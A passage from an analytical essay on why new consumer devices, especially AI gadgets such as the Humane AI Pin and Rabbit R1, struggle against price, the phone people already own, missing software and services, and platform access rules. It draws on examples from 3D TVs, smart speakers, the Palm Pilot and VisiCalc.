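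At first, shipments of 3D televisions grew as the price view would predict. Makers shipped 2.25 million sets worldwide in 2010 and more than 41 million in 2012, according to Digital Journal's *3D TV is finally officially dead*. rAVe Pubs reported shipments of 233 million televisions of all kinds in 2012, so about 18% had 3D. An analyst at the research firm DisplaySearch said panel makers had pushed the feature "via lower prices" (Satellite Markets, *Shipments of 3D LCD TV Panels Reach 21M in 2011*, 2012). DisplaySearch expected the growth to continue, and forecast around 180 million 3D sets in 2019 (cited in Suciu, *What's wrong with 3D?*, 2012).

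Shipments of 3D TVs were already falling by 2013. *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*, a CNET article from January 2017, puts 3D sets at 23% of American spending on televisions in 2012, 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016. LG and Sony, the last two big brands to offer 3D, dropped it in 2017.

The early shipment figures had overstated demand, because many people who wanted a large, good television got 3D with it whether they cared about it or not. Thayer's *Fewer U.S. Consumers Interested in Buying New TVs* reports that when IHS surveyed 1,000 Americans in August 2013, only 9% owned a 3D set, and 22% of those owners had never used the 3D function. Only about 10% of the people without a 3D set were interested in buying one within a year. The overwhelming majority said they had no need for one, even though price was the most important factor for the same respondents when they chose a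 television.

People's objections also changed as 3D sets got cheaper. In NPD's February 2011 survey of 2,000 people, the main deterrents were price and the glasses that every viewer had to wear. NPD's Ross Rubin expected the glasses to overtake price as the premium shrank. According to NPD figures in TWICE, the glasses ranked ahead of price among people who didn't want any 3D device. This would be expected if price cuts win over people who object only to price, leaving those with other objections.

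Cheaper glasses didn't save 3D either. The "active" kind, which contained electronics, were expensive, and a family needed several pairs, so a defender of the price view could count them as part of the price. But LG and others also sold sets that worked with "passive" glasses, which Suciu describes as far cheaper.

The final figures exaggerate the loss of interest, since nobody can buy a feature that makers have removed. BuzzFeed News (2014) reported that Vizio dropped 3D from its whole range at the start of 2014, when many rivals still offered it. But makers dropped 3D for commercial reasons. LG's Tim Alessi told CNET that research on how people chose televisions had shown 3D was "not a top buying consideration", and that owners didn't seem to use it much. Samsung also blamed a lack of demand. If millions of people had been willing to pay even $150 extra for 3D, at least one large maker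 would probably have kept selling it.

3D television therefore looks more like the invented case in which most people have no use for the gadget at any price. Price cuts helped spread the feature for two years but did little to make people want to use it. A shortage of 3D programmes also held it back, and cheaper sets could not fix that directly.

### What AI devices have cost

AI devices have launched at very different prices, and the cheaper ones have not always done better.

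| Device | Launch price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo speaker (2014) | $199 | $50 for the smaller Echo Dot by late 2016 |
| Ray-Ban Stories camera glasses (2021) | $299 | $299 for the 2023 successor, which gained an AI assistant, and $379 for the 2025 version |
| Humane AI Pin (2024) | $699 plus $24 a month | $499 plus $24 a month from October 2024 |
| Rabbit R1 handheld assistant (2024) | $199, no subscription | No large cut in its first year |

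Smart speakers are the best evidence for the price view. Amazon cut the price of the Echo Dot to about $30 for the 2017 holidays and said it was the best-selling product on its site that season. By the early 2020s, roughly a third of American adults owned a smart speaker. At $30, people could buy one out of curiosity or give one as a present. Amazon could charge so little partly because it wasn't relying on the hardware for profit. But Google had also entered the market, and both companies kept adding features, so price was not the only thing that changed.

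Ray-Ban Stories and the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses both started at $299, but several times as many pairs of the newer glasses sold over a similar period. They had a better camera and better sound, and Meta added an AI assistant. Inflation had made $299 slightly cheaper in real terms by 2023, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Many people who had turned down the first version at $299 must have wanted a better product, or at least needed to hear more about it.

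Humane cut the pin to 71% of its launch price, not far from the 63% at which sales of the products in *Will It Ever Fly?* took off on average. But the cost of the pin with two years of its compulsory subscription fell by only 16%, from $1,275 to $1,075. Humane stopped selling the pin in February 2025, four months after the cut, so its failure doesn't show how many people would have bought one for $100.

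The Rabbit R1 is a better test of whether a low price attracts ordinary buyers. At launch it cost less than a third as much as the pin and had no subscription. It drew a burst of early orders but did not become a common household product. The low price was clearly not enough, although a cheap device that worked better might have done well.

People who held off buying a Humane pin also avoided the risk of losing the service it depended on, which the camcorder model leaves out. A camcorder bought in 2000 still worked after better ones came out, but Humane shut down the pin's service at the end of February 2025. Pins that customers had received less than a year earlier lost nearly all their functions.

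## The view that a new device loses to the phone people already own

A cheaper and more reliable AI Pin would still have had to compete with the phone its buyer already owned. The view that new devices lose this competition has a psychological version and an economic one. In the psychological version, people overvalue what they already own, so they may not switch even to a better product. In the economic version, they correctly judge that their phone already does nearly everything the new device offers.

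### Gourville's argument

*Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (Gourville, 2006), an article for managers in *Harvard Business Review*, is the best-known statement of the psychological form of this view. Gourville wanted to explain why people reject products that are better than the ones they use.

Gourville argued that buyers judge a new product against what they already have. They see whatever it does better as a gain, and whatever it does worse or newly requires of them as a loss. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called loss aversion. Gourville estimated that losses weigh about three times as much. Developers, after months or years of work, treat the new product as normal and overrate its benefits, also by a factor of about three.

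Suppose a gadget offers gains worth 10 points and takes away things worth 4, for a net gain of 6. A buyer who counts losses triple gets 10 − 3 × 4 = −2 and doesn't buy it. A developer who counts gains triple gets 3 × 10 − 4 = 26 and can't understand why it isn't selling.

Gourville then sorted new products by how much the product itself changes and how much people have to change their behaviour to use it.

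| | Small change in behaviour | Large change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change in product** | Easy sell (toothbrush with an angled head) | Sure failure (Dvorak keyboard, which is slightly faster but has to be learned from scratch) |
| **Large change in product** | Smash hit (Google's search engine) | Long haul (mobile phone) |

DVD players and TiVo's digital video recorders both went on sale in the United States in the late 1990s. By the end of 2005, Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players but only 4 million TiVos. Gourville thought the TiVo was the bigger improvement, since it could pause live television, but a DVD player fitted habits people already had. He classed the TiVo as a "long haul", which was a fair forecast for digital recorders in general, since about half of American households had one by the mid-2010s, usually inside the box their cable or satellite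 company supplied.

The grid is harder to use before a launch, because people can disagree about how large a product's benefit is and the grid provides no way to measure it. Humane's founders would surely have called the AI Pin a long haul, while a reviewer who found that it did nothing better than a phone would have called it a sure failure.

Gourville also advised companies to look for people who don't yet own the rival product. Burton did this by selling snowboards to young people who had not become skiers. The advice is of little use to the maker of an AI device, because nearly everyone who might buy one already has a phone.

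One of Gourville's main examples was the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter unveiled in 2001. The company sold about 6,000 in the 18 months after launch, against projections of 50,000 to 100,000. Riders could run errands faster but gave up the exercise of a brisk walk. By Gourville's account, they would have felt the loss more than the gain.

But there are simpler explanations, since a Segway cost about $5,000 and some cities banned it from their pavements. Companies later began renting out electric kick scooters by the minute. These also replaced a brisk walk, yet Americans took 38.5 million trips on shared scooters in 2018, according to the National Association of City Transportation Officials.

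### The nine-to-one figure

Gourville's most quoted claim is a nine-to-one mismatch between what developers think buyers want and what buyers really want. The article's summary presents this as a finding from studies, but in the text Gourville multiplies the buyers' factor of three by the developers' factor of three, and he did not measure the result on product launches.

In the example above, the actual ratio of gains to losses is 10 to 4. The developer triples the gains and sees 30 to 4, or 7.5, while the buyer triples the losses and sees 10 to 12, or about 0.83. The developer's ratio is nine times the buyer's, whatever the actual gains and losses, because three times three is nine.

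Experiments do support the buyers' factor, and many of them used coffee mugs. In one from 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some people mugs and asked at which prices from 25 cents to $9.25 they would sell them. A second group, without mugs, chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the owners valued a mug at $7.12 on average and the others at $3.12. This gap is called the endowment effect.

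Knetsch had run a simpler test in 1989. When students could choose between a mug and a large bar of chocolate, 56% took the mug. But of the students who started with a mug, only 11% wanted to exchange it for chocolate, and only 10% of those who started with chocolate wanted a mug. That reluctance to swap is an example of status quo bias.

Gourville reports that such experiments usually give a factor between two and four, and he uses three. In the worked example, the buyer's total is +2 if losses count double, −2 if they count triple and −6 if they count four times, so the gadget may sell or fail depending on where in that range the factor falls.

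Gourville's factor for how much developers overrate their own products has less support. He cites research on the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they predict what others will do, but he gives no measurement of the factor itself.

Economists have since questioned how far the mug results apply. In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) suspected that earlier participants had misunderstood the unusual pricing procedure or asked for too much out of bargaining habit. When they explained the procedure carefully, kept answers anonymous and let people practise for real money, the gap for mugs disappeared.

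John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, repeated the swapping test at a sports-card show, using two pieces of memorabilia of similar value. Dealers swapped about 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from people with no bias. Ordinary visitors swapped about 23% of the time, but the frequent traders among them behaved much like the dealers.

Owners may also ask a high price because they don't want to be cheated. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes experiments by Weaver and Frederick in which the gap vanished when people valued a mug at what they thought it cost in the shops. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, quotes a critic who denies that people have any general tendency to avoid losses more than they pursue gains. That probably goes too far. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, by Alexander Brown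 and colleagues (2024), pooled 607 published estimates and found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average.

It is unclear which of these results applies to phones. Most owners have replaced a phone several times, so in that respect they are more like List's dealers than like students who have just received a mug. But hardly anyone has given up a phone for something other than a phone.

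### What a second device adds

The economic form needs no bias at all. If people already have a phone, a second device is worth only what it adds.

Suppose someone without a phone would value the AI Pin's functions at $1,500 over two years. If a phone already supplies 90% of that value, the pin is worth $150 to a phone owner, but the pin and two years of its subscription cost $1,275 at launch. Making the pin somewhat better at what a phone already does would not close that gap, and phones keep improving too. To justify its price, the pin would have to do something valuable that a phone can't do, or make everyday tasks much more convenient.

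By this reasoning, phones should have displaced separate devices whose functions they could copy, and they did. Apple sold nearly 55 million iPods in its 2008 financial year but only about 14 million in 2014, by which time iPhones could play the same music. Camera makers shipped about 109 million compact digital cameras in 2010 and fewer than 2 million in 2023, according to CIPA, the Japanese industry's trade association. In late 2009, Google began offering free spoken directions on Android phones. Garmin, a leading maker of car navigation devices, took in about $2.5 billion from its automotive and mobile business in 2008 and less than $1 billion from its automotive business in 2016.

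Phones did not have to be better than the devices they displaced. Early phone cameras took much worse pictures than compact cameras, but people had them at hand when something happened. Before long, they could also send the picture to a friend immediately. They had already paid for the phone and were already carrying it, so each extra function cost them almost nothing and gave them nothing more to carry.

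Phones were not the only cause. Streaming services changed how people got their music, for example, and car makers built navigation into dashboards. But a separate device could survive if it did some things better than a phone, as cameras with interchangeable lenses did for sport, wildlife and professional work. Their shipments fell from about 20 million in 2012 to about 6 million in 2023, a much smaller drop than for compact cameras.

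An AI assistant is easier to add to a phone than any of these. Taking photographs requires a lens and a sensor, and navigation requires a satellite receiver. An assistant that runs on remote servers requires only an internet connection and a way to ask questions and receive answers, which every smartphone has. OpenAI released a ChatGPT app for the iPhone in May 2023, almost a year before Humane shipped its first pins.

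### The Humane AI Pin

Former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno founded Humane in 2018. They raised $230 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). They announced the AI Pin in late 2023 as a possible replacement for the smartphone.

The pin attached to the wearer's clothes and had no screen. People spoke to it or touched it, and a small laser projected text and controls onto the palm of the hand. The pin could take photographs, search the web, make calls, play music and summarise messages. It was never quite clear how completely it was meant to replace the phone. According to the personal blog lmnt.me, Chaudhri posted "the smartphone is dead", while Bongiorno wrote about a year later that people would use their phones "less, or differently".

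The pin's monthly subscription included a separate mobile connection. The New York Sun's *AI Pin Startup Humane Shuts Down and Sells to HP* reports that this connection came with a new phone number and that owners could not call or text from their existing one. For anyone who hoped to leave their phone at home, losing the use of their number was the kind of loss Gourville described.

A few days before reviews of the device came out in April 2024, Humane's founders gathered their employees and warned them to expect bad ones, according to *‘This is going to be painful’* (2024), a New York Times article carried by The Star. Lazzaro (2025), in *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils of the AI 'race'*, lists complaints about failed tasks, slow or inaccurate answers, short battery life and the projector's poor resolution. Marques Brownlee, a popular YouTube reviewer, called the device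 "the worst product I've ever reviewed" and said it did nothing better than a smartphone. In June, Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire.

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year. By early April it had about 10,000 orders, according to Engadget's *Humane is said to be seeking a $1 billion buyout*. In August, The Verge published internal documents with later figures, which other outlets reported differently. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell them* reports that 10,000 pins were sold and 3,000 returned, leaving 7,000 with customers. Quartz includes accessories in the 10,000. MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024) puts total sales at about $9 million and returns at $1 million.

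These figures don't fit together well. At $699 each, $1 million would cover only about 1,400 pins, so the 3,000 may come from subtraction rather than a count of returns. If all 10,000 units were pins, customers returned between 14% and 30% of them. Either way, customers returned more pins than they bought between May and August.

The returns are hard to explain with the psychological form of this view. If people overvalue whatever they own, buyers should have grown attached to the pin too, yet many returned it within weeks. The returns fit the economic form, but any theory would predict that people readily give up a product that works as badly as the pin did.

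Humane tried to sell itself for as much as $1 billion. In October it began selling the pin at a lower price without some of the original accessories, and by December it was offering the pin's software for phones and smart speakers, according to Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead*. In February 2025, HP agreed to a $116 million deal to acquire the software and more than 300 patents and patent applications, and to hire many of Humane's engineers (HP, 2025).

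HP did not take on the pins themselves. Owners got ten days' notice of the shutdown (Consumer Reports, *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*, 2025), and Humane offered refunds only on pins shipped within the previous 90 days. Gruber (2025) estimates that people who bought a pin at launch had spent at least $1,000 by then.

### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit's R1 was a much smaller risk for buyers, at $199 with no subscription. It was a bright orange handheld with a screen, a scroll wheel, a camera and a push-to-talk button. The company's founder, Jesse Lyu, presented it in January 2024 as an assistant that would operate apps and websites for its owner, for tasks such as ordering a meal or planning a holiday. Rabbit took 50,000 advance orders in five days, according to Fast Company.

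The R1 could do far less than that when it arrived in the spring. It worked with only four outside services, and The Verge's reviewer never managed to get an Uber ride or a DoorDash meal through it. The review said the R1 was best understood as a companion to a smartphone, and GZERO Media wrote that "phones don't need friends". Later in 2024, Lyu demonstrated newer software to a City AM reporter. *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget* reports that it froze during a word game and that a more advanced version garbled an email and failed to send it.

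Even so, Rabbit sold about 100,000 R1s within a few months, roughly ten times as many as Humane sold of its pin. It is less clear how many people used them. The Verge's *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time* first reported 5,000 daily users, then corrected this to 5,000 people using the device at the same moment.

The correction greatly changes the figure's meaning. If 5% of all R1s were in use at any given moment, the average R1 would be in use for 1.2 hours a day, which is hard to believe given the reviews. Lyu may have counted every device that was switched on, or given the number for the busiest time of day. Nobody can work out the number of daily or weekly users from this figure.

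Lyu's description of the users is more helpful. In *The Rabbit R1 is an example of the AI industry’s...* (Lazzaro, 2024), he said that the main group was teenagers, followed by older people who found one button easier than a phone's apps, doctors who needed translation when they spoke to patients, and truck drivers who couldn't handle a phone at the wheel. The older people and truck drivers, and possibly the doctors, found a phone awkward to use, so the R1 added more for them than it would for most phone owners. This fits the economic form of the view, although Lyu was selling the device.

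Rabbit's improvements to the R1 increasingly depended on other hardware. Rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026) describes an update that let owners plug the R1 into a computer and have it operate the computer's programs. In September 2026 the company released OS3, which rabbit (2026) advertises as an operating system "for every device". People can use it through a web browser or a messaging app without an R1.

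Rabbit has stopped making the R1 and is selling the remaining stock, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). It plans no successor, and its next device will be a small computer for people who write software with AI. After regulations blocked a launch in India in 2025, some employees went on strike over unpaid wages, though Lyu says Rabbit has since raised more money and is stable.

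Lyu still considers the R1 a business success. He told Wired that Rabbit had shipped more than 100,000 units, that customers had returned fewer than 5% of them, and that the gross margin was 45% to 50%. But sales had already reached 100,000 in 2024, so they may have been slow since then. The low return rate also doesn't show that people liked the R1, because it's easy to keep a cheap device with no monthly fee and not use it.

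Humane and Rabbit both started with a separate device and ended up offering their software for hardware that people already owned. Both companies had a strong incentive to avoid that outcome, which makes it good evidence of the phone's strength.

### Devices that work with the phone

Both products worked badly, so their failures don't show how a good separate AI device would have sold. The designer Jony Ive, who is developing hardware with OpenAI, called them "very poor products", The Verge reported. Lyu objected to the comparison with Humane, which he described as "a company that stopped trying".

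Lyu also argued that critics were judging the R1 too early, since the first iPhone had no app store. But the iPhone was already a good phone, music player and web browser when it went on sale, and Apple opened the App Store about a year later. The R1 did little at launch that its owner's phone could not do.

Tablet computers are a better example of a category that recovered from a poor start. Several manufacturers sold tablets with Microsoft's software from 2002, but few people bought them. Apple then sold about 15 million iPads in the last nine months of 2010. Most buyers must already have had a phone and a computer that could do much the same things, but an iPad was more comfortable for reading or watching a film on the sofa.

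Other devices have succeeded as additions to the phone, including smartwatches and, above all, wireless earbuds. Analysts estimate that companies were shipping roughly 300 million pairs a year by the early 2020s. Earbuds give the listener private sound without a cable, which a phone can't do by itself, and anyone used to headphones has almost nothing to learn. Because they rely on the phone for music, calls and an internet connection, they can be small and fairly cheap.

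Gourville also recommended eliminating the old product where possible. He gave the example of Canada, which withdrew its one-dollar notes after introducing a dollar coin, while the United States kept its notes and struggled to get people to use the coins. Apple helped its own earbuds in a similar way in 2016, when it removed the headphone socket from the iPhone and announced AirPods at the same event. No maker of an AI pin could take a similar step against the phone.

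Large companies still see room for new devices. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and others are developing AI wearables and speakers. Altman remarked in 2024 that people probably didn't need a standalone device for AI, but OpenAI now reportedly plans to launch a speaker in 2027, according to Barr (2026), in *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?*

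## The view that a device fails for lack of software, services and other users

Some devices may stay niche simply because there is too little to do with them. A games console, however cheap and well made, is useless without games. Many new devices start with much less to do than wireless earbuds, which people could use for the music and calls already on their phones from the day the earbuds went on sale.

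Economists explain this with network effects. In a direct network effect, a product becomes more useful to each owner as more people own it. The usual example is the telephone, because each new owner is one more person to call. An indirect network effect works through complements, the products and services that make a device more useful. A game console with many owners attracts more games, so the owners benefit each other only indirectly.

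Gandal, Kende and Rob (1997), in *The Dynamics of Technological Adoption in Hardware/Software Systems*, describe a "waiting game" that can arise between buyers and developers. Buyers hesitate to buy the hardware until they are sure of enough software, and developers hesitate to write software until enough people own the hardware. Both are being sensible, yet the device can fail even if everyone would have gained had they acted at the same time.

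### One device, two outcomes

Suppose a new gadget goes on sale in a country of 10 million households, and developers find it worthwhile to supply one app for every 50,000 owners. The last column of the table shows how many households would want the gadget with that many apps available.

| Owners | Apps developers supply | Households that want the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 10 | 0.5 million |
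| 1 million | 20 | 0.7 million |
| 2 million | 40 | 2 million |
| 3 million | 60 | 3.8 million |
| 5 million | 100 | 5.6 million |
| 6 million | 120 | 6 million |
| 7 million | 140 | 6.3 million |

When the gadget has half a million owners, developers supply ten apps, which are enough to keep only half a million households interested, so the market can stay there indefinitely. It can also stay at 6 million owners and 120 apps. The same gadget, at the same price and with the same potential buyers, can therefore settle at 5% of households or at 60%.

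Two million owners is the tipping point. If the maker gave away enough gadgets to reach 1 million owners, the number would gradually fall as gadgets broke and some owners didn't replace them. If it reached 3 million, new apps would attract more buyers, who would attract more apps, until there were 6 million owners. The maker could get past the tipping point by selling at a loss, by writing apps itself, or by making the gadget work with software people already have. It could also persuade developers that 6 million people will buy the gadget, since they would then write the apps that attract those buyers.

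But the trap exists only because households in the example care a lot about apps. If they cared less, and more households wanted the gadget than owned it at every level of ownership below 6 million, sales would grow without any help. Whether a real device faces this trap therefore depends on how much software affects its sales.

### Organisers, televisions and CD players

In *Empirical Analysis of Indirect Network Effects*, Nair, Chintagunta and Dubé (2004) measured the network effect for handheld organisers, pocket computers that held a calendar and an address book. Organisers running Palm's operating system needed different software from those running Microsoft's. By July 2002, the network effect accounted for about 22% of Palm's sales advantage, and price and features accounted for the rest.

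Those percentages are shares of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of Palm sales to Microsoft sales. For example, if Palm devices had outsold Microsoft ones by four to one, price and features alone would have given Palm a lead of nearly three to one, and the network effect would have added the rest. This effect is modest, but it concerns only the competition between the two formats. A shortage of software could hurt both and keep the whole category small without changing the ratio between them. Nair and colleagues found that a lack of outside software did slow the growth of both.

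In *Indirect Network Effects in New Product Growth* (2007), Stremersch, Tellis and colleagues compared the years in which hardware sales and the amount of software took off in nine markets to see which came first. The data come from the United States, except for CD players (Britain) and Laserdisc and i-mode (both Japan).

| Market | Hardware takeoff | Software takeoff | Software available at hardware takeoff |
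|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white television | 1947 | 1948 | 7 stations |
| CD players | 1985 | 1988 | 5,000 titles |
| Laserdisc (films on large discs) | 1983 | 1985 | 649 titles |
| i-mode (internet on mobile phones) | 2000 | 2001 | 10,000 sites |
| World Wide Web | 1994 | 1995 | 2.2 million host computers |
| Colour television | 1956 | 1956 | 560 hours of programmes a year |
| DVD | 1999 | 1999 | 3,084 titles |
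| Game Boy | 1991 | 1991 | 156 games |
| CD-ROM (computer discs) | 1990 | 1988 | 1,522 titles |

Hardware took off first in five markets and software in only one. A second test used the whole history of each market. Only for CD players did the number of titles in one year help to predict hardware sales in the next, after allowing for price and earlier sales. The number of hardware owners helped to predict the supply of software in five markets.

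Stremersch and colleagues concluded that many people buy hardware without caring how large its library is, and that makers need a few exciting applications more than a huge catalogue. The Game Boy often came with the puzzle game Tetris, which was reason enough for many people to buy one. Early web users had email and could also make their own pages.

The order of takeoff is less certain than the table suggests. In three of the five markets where hardware took off first, it led by only one year, which the researchers consider too little to mean much. They also dated the takeoff of colour television six years earlier than Golder and Tellis had, and if the later date is right, the programmes took off first. The second test had only 6 to 15 years of data for each market, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

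Some hardware also came first because its makers were paying for the software. Television manufacturers such as RCA owned many early stations and covered the stations' losses with money from selling sets. Pioneer, the leading maker of Laserdisc players, was also the most important publisher of discs. These companies provided software themselves instead of waiting for others to do it, which suggests they thought software mattered.

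Like most diffusion data, the sample also leaves out products that failed, so it can't show how many of them had too little software at launch.

CD players are the most thoroughly studied case. They should show a strong effect because they could not play records or cassettes, so a new buyer had no music to play on them, whereas a colour television could show black-and-white programmes. Using American data from 1985 to 1992, Gandal and colleagues found that a wider choice of discs increased sales of players, and that higher sales of players increased the choice of discs.

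The estimated effect of discs on sales of players depended on an assumption about how much weight buyers gave to the future. With the paper's preferred value, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but with a higher value it was clear. The effect of players on the supply of discs was clear either way. In the published version of the paper, from 2000, discs clearly raised sales of players, while the effect of players on discs was uncertain, according to Stremersch and colleagues. So even in this case, researchers agree that discs and players were connected but not on which one led.

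### How much one hit can do

Counting a console's games ignores differences in their quality. In *The Effect of Superstar Software on Hardware Sales in System Markets*, Binken and Stremersch (2008) studied games of exceptional quality on 11 consoles in the American market between 1993 and 2004. The release of one such game raised its console's sales by an average of 14%, or about 167,000 units, over five months, after which the effect disappeared. Exclusive games raised a console's sales no more than games also available on rival consoles, but they denied rivals a similar boost.

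A 14% rise for five months helps a console that is already selling, but it would not save a device that hardly anyone wants. These consoles belonged to a familiar category, and a hit might do more for a new kind of device, whose buyers don't yet know what it is for.

The best use of a maker's money may also change as a device ages. Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, studied American console sales from 1994 to 2002. They found that a low price was particularly effective soon after launch, while adding games increased sales most in the middle of a console's life.

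The 3DO console of 1993 shows how a plan to attract developers can go wrong. The company behind it hoped to get a large selection of games by charging publishers only $3 a copy, about a fifth of what they paid for a Super Nintendo game. But it let other companies make the console, and they received no royalties from games, so they could not afford to sell the hardware cheaply as Nintendo did. The console cost two to three times as much as its rivals and never won more than 2% of the market.

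### The Newton and the Palm Pilot

Apple began selling the first Newton, a handheld organiser that turned handwriting into text, in August 1993 for $699. Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, had coined the term "personal digital assistant" for such devices. According to Time's *Newton, Reconsidered* (2012), the trade paper MacWEEK had reported that Apple expected to sell a million in the first year, and Apple sold 50,000 in the first three months.

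One writer bought an unused Apple Newton on eBay and spent six weeks with it. The device compared each handwritten word with a dictionary of 10,000 words and usually failed on words that weren't in it, which included most names. It was about the size of a videotape. Buyers had to pay extra for the cable and software that connected it to a computer, and Apple's email service for it wasn't ready until months after launch. Later models read handwriting far better, but none sold well, and Apple discontinued the line in 1998.

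Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm, had also failed with a pen-based organiser in 1993. A former Palm employee told Datamation that Hawkins then decided people mainly needed to look up phone numbers and see their schedule, so the company removed almost everything else. The Palm Pilot of 1996 was much smaller than the Newton and started at $299. It came with a cradle and software that copied the calendar and address book to and from a computer. Palm's parent company sold about a million in 18 months, according to the Computer History Museum.

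The Pilot's most important complement was the computer already on the buyer's desk, so Palm didn't have to wait for developers to write many programs before the organiser was useful. Rivals soon copied the link to the PC, and within two years nearly all handheld computers could exchange data with one (Chwelos, Berndt and Cockburn, 2004, *Faster, Smaller, Cheaper*). Palm also licensed its operating system to other manufacturers, and 70% of the organisers sold in the United States in 2002 used it.

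We can't credit all of this to the connection with the PC, because the Pilot was also cheaper, smaller and easier to write on. Palm had earlier sold the Pilot's writing system, Graffiti, as an add-on for the Newton, and Time's writer found it almost flawless there. Newton owners could therefore pay extra to fix the handwriting problem, but they couldn't change the device's size or price.

Palm solved the problem of complements well enough to build a good business, but organisers were still a small part of the computer market when phones began to take over their functions. Chwelos and colleagues report that organisers made up almost 6% of the personal computing devices shipped worldwide in 2003, ten years after the Newton's launch.

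### VisiCalc and the Apple II

VisiCalc is the usual example of a single program that led people to buy a computer. Released for the Apple II in October 1979, it was the first spreadsheet for personal computers. A shopkeeper could change one price and see every total that depended on it change too, instead of redoing a page of sums by hand. Many customers bought an Apple specifically to run VisiCalc, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software*. The program cost $100 and the computer about $2,000, and for the first year VisiCalc ran only on the Apple II.

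Some accounts go further and credit VisiCalc with more than a quarter of Apple II sales in 1979. That is hard to believe, since the first copy shipped on 17 October, and *VisiCalc 1979*, an account from the publisher's side, puts shipments by the end of that month at 1,293 copies. The program must have influenced sales mostly in later years, and among businesses. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said that small businesses bought 90% of Apple IIs, rather than the hobbyists he and Steve Jobs had expected.

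VisiCalc gave a new group of buyers a reason to own a computer, which is more than the average hit game did for a console. But it did not put computers in ordinary homes, and personal computer sales took off only in 1982.

### Permission to act

An AI assistant needs little from other companies to answer questions, but to book a table, pay a bill or reply to a message, it needs access to another company's service and to the owner's account there. For such tasks, that access is the assistant's most important complement. The Rabbit R1, for example, launched with only four outside services. An assistant may also need permission from the phone's maker.

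Some companies have willingly granted access. Amazon announced in February 2025 that Alexa+, the new version of its voice assistant, would work with Uber and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, among others. In October 2025, OpenAI let outside companies offer their services inside ChatGPT, starting with a group that included Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so OpenAI could offer these partners an existing audience, which the maker of a new pin or pendant can't.

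A shared technical standard has made it easier for small device makers to attract services before they have many users. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to outside services, in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A service provider can now build one connection for several assistants without relying on the success of a particular device, though the standard doesn't require it to build one.

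Other companies have refused for reasons that would remain even if more people owned the device. A games publisher benefits when more people own the console, but an online shop may prefer that its customers not use an assistant, because the assistant comes between the shop and the shopper. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who paid to be seen by people browsing its site. Software that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item bypasses those advertisements.

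In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon said that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that an assistant working for a customer should be allowed to do whatever the customer may do. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. If courts settle on the judge's view, an assistant will need permission from both the customer and the shop, so a shop will be able to shut out every assistant except its own.

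Controlling the phone doesn't solve this problem either, because app makers can still block the assistant. In December 2025, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone in China with an assistant that could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Within days, some owners had trouble logging in to WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and shopping and banking apps restricted the assistant too. ByteDance switched off the assistant's use of WeChat and limited what it could do in financial apps.

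Makers of glasses, pendants and watches also depend on phone companies, because most of their products rely on a phone. Apple decides what an outside device or app can do on an iPhone, including whether the app can keep running in the background. In March 2025, Eric Migicovsky, the founder of the smartwatch maker Pebble, complained that his watches could not send text messages from an iPhone, although Apple's own watch can.

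The European Union has gone furthest in trying to change this. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies to give rivals free access to the phone operating system features that their own products use. In March 2025, the European Commission told Apple how to apply the rule to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. Apple had to let these devices show iPhone notifications, pair as easily as its own accessories and exchange data faster, with the changes arriving in stages.

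Apple challenged the decision in court, arguing that rivals could collect private information that Apple itself can't see, including the full text of notifications. The concern is reasonable, since a device that reads a person's messages aloud has to receive them first. The argument also serves Apple's commercial interests, because it sells competing devices. In January 2026, the Commission opened a similar proceeding on Android, to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services the same access to the phone that its own assistant, Gemini, has.

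Japan has taken a narrower step. When a new competition law took full effect in December 2025, Apple began letting iPhone owners there use the side button to start another company's voice assistant instead of Siri.

European regulators have used ordinary competition law as well. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, saying they strained a system built for companies to talk to their customers. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy, and the Commission opened its own investigation.

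None of these rules requires a restaurant chain or an airline to accept bookings from an assistant. They also don't favour separate devices, because if regulators make companies open up the phone's side button, notifications and messaging apps, an assistant that runs as an ordinary phone app gains the same access as one in a pendant.

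## The view that most failed devices met no lasting need

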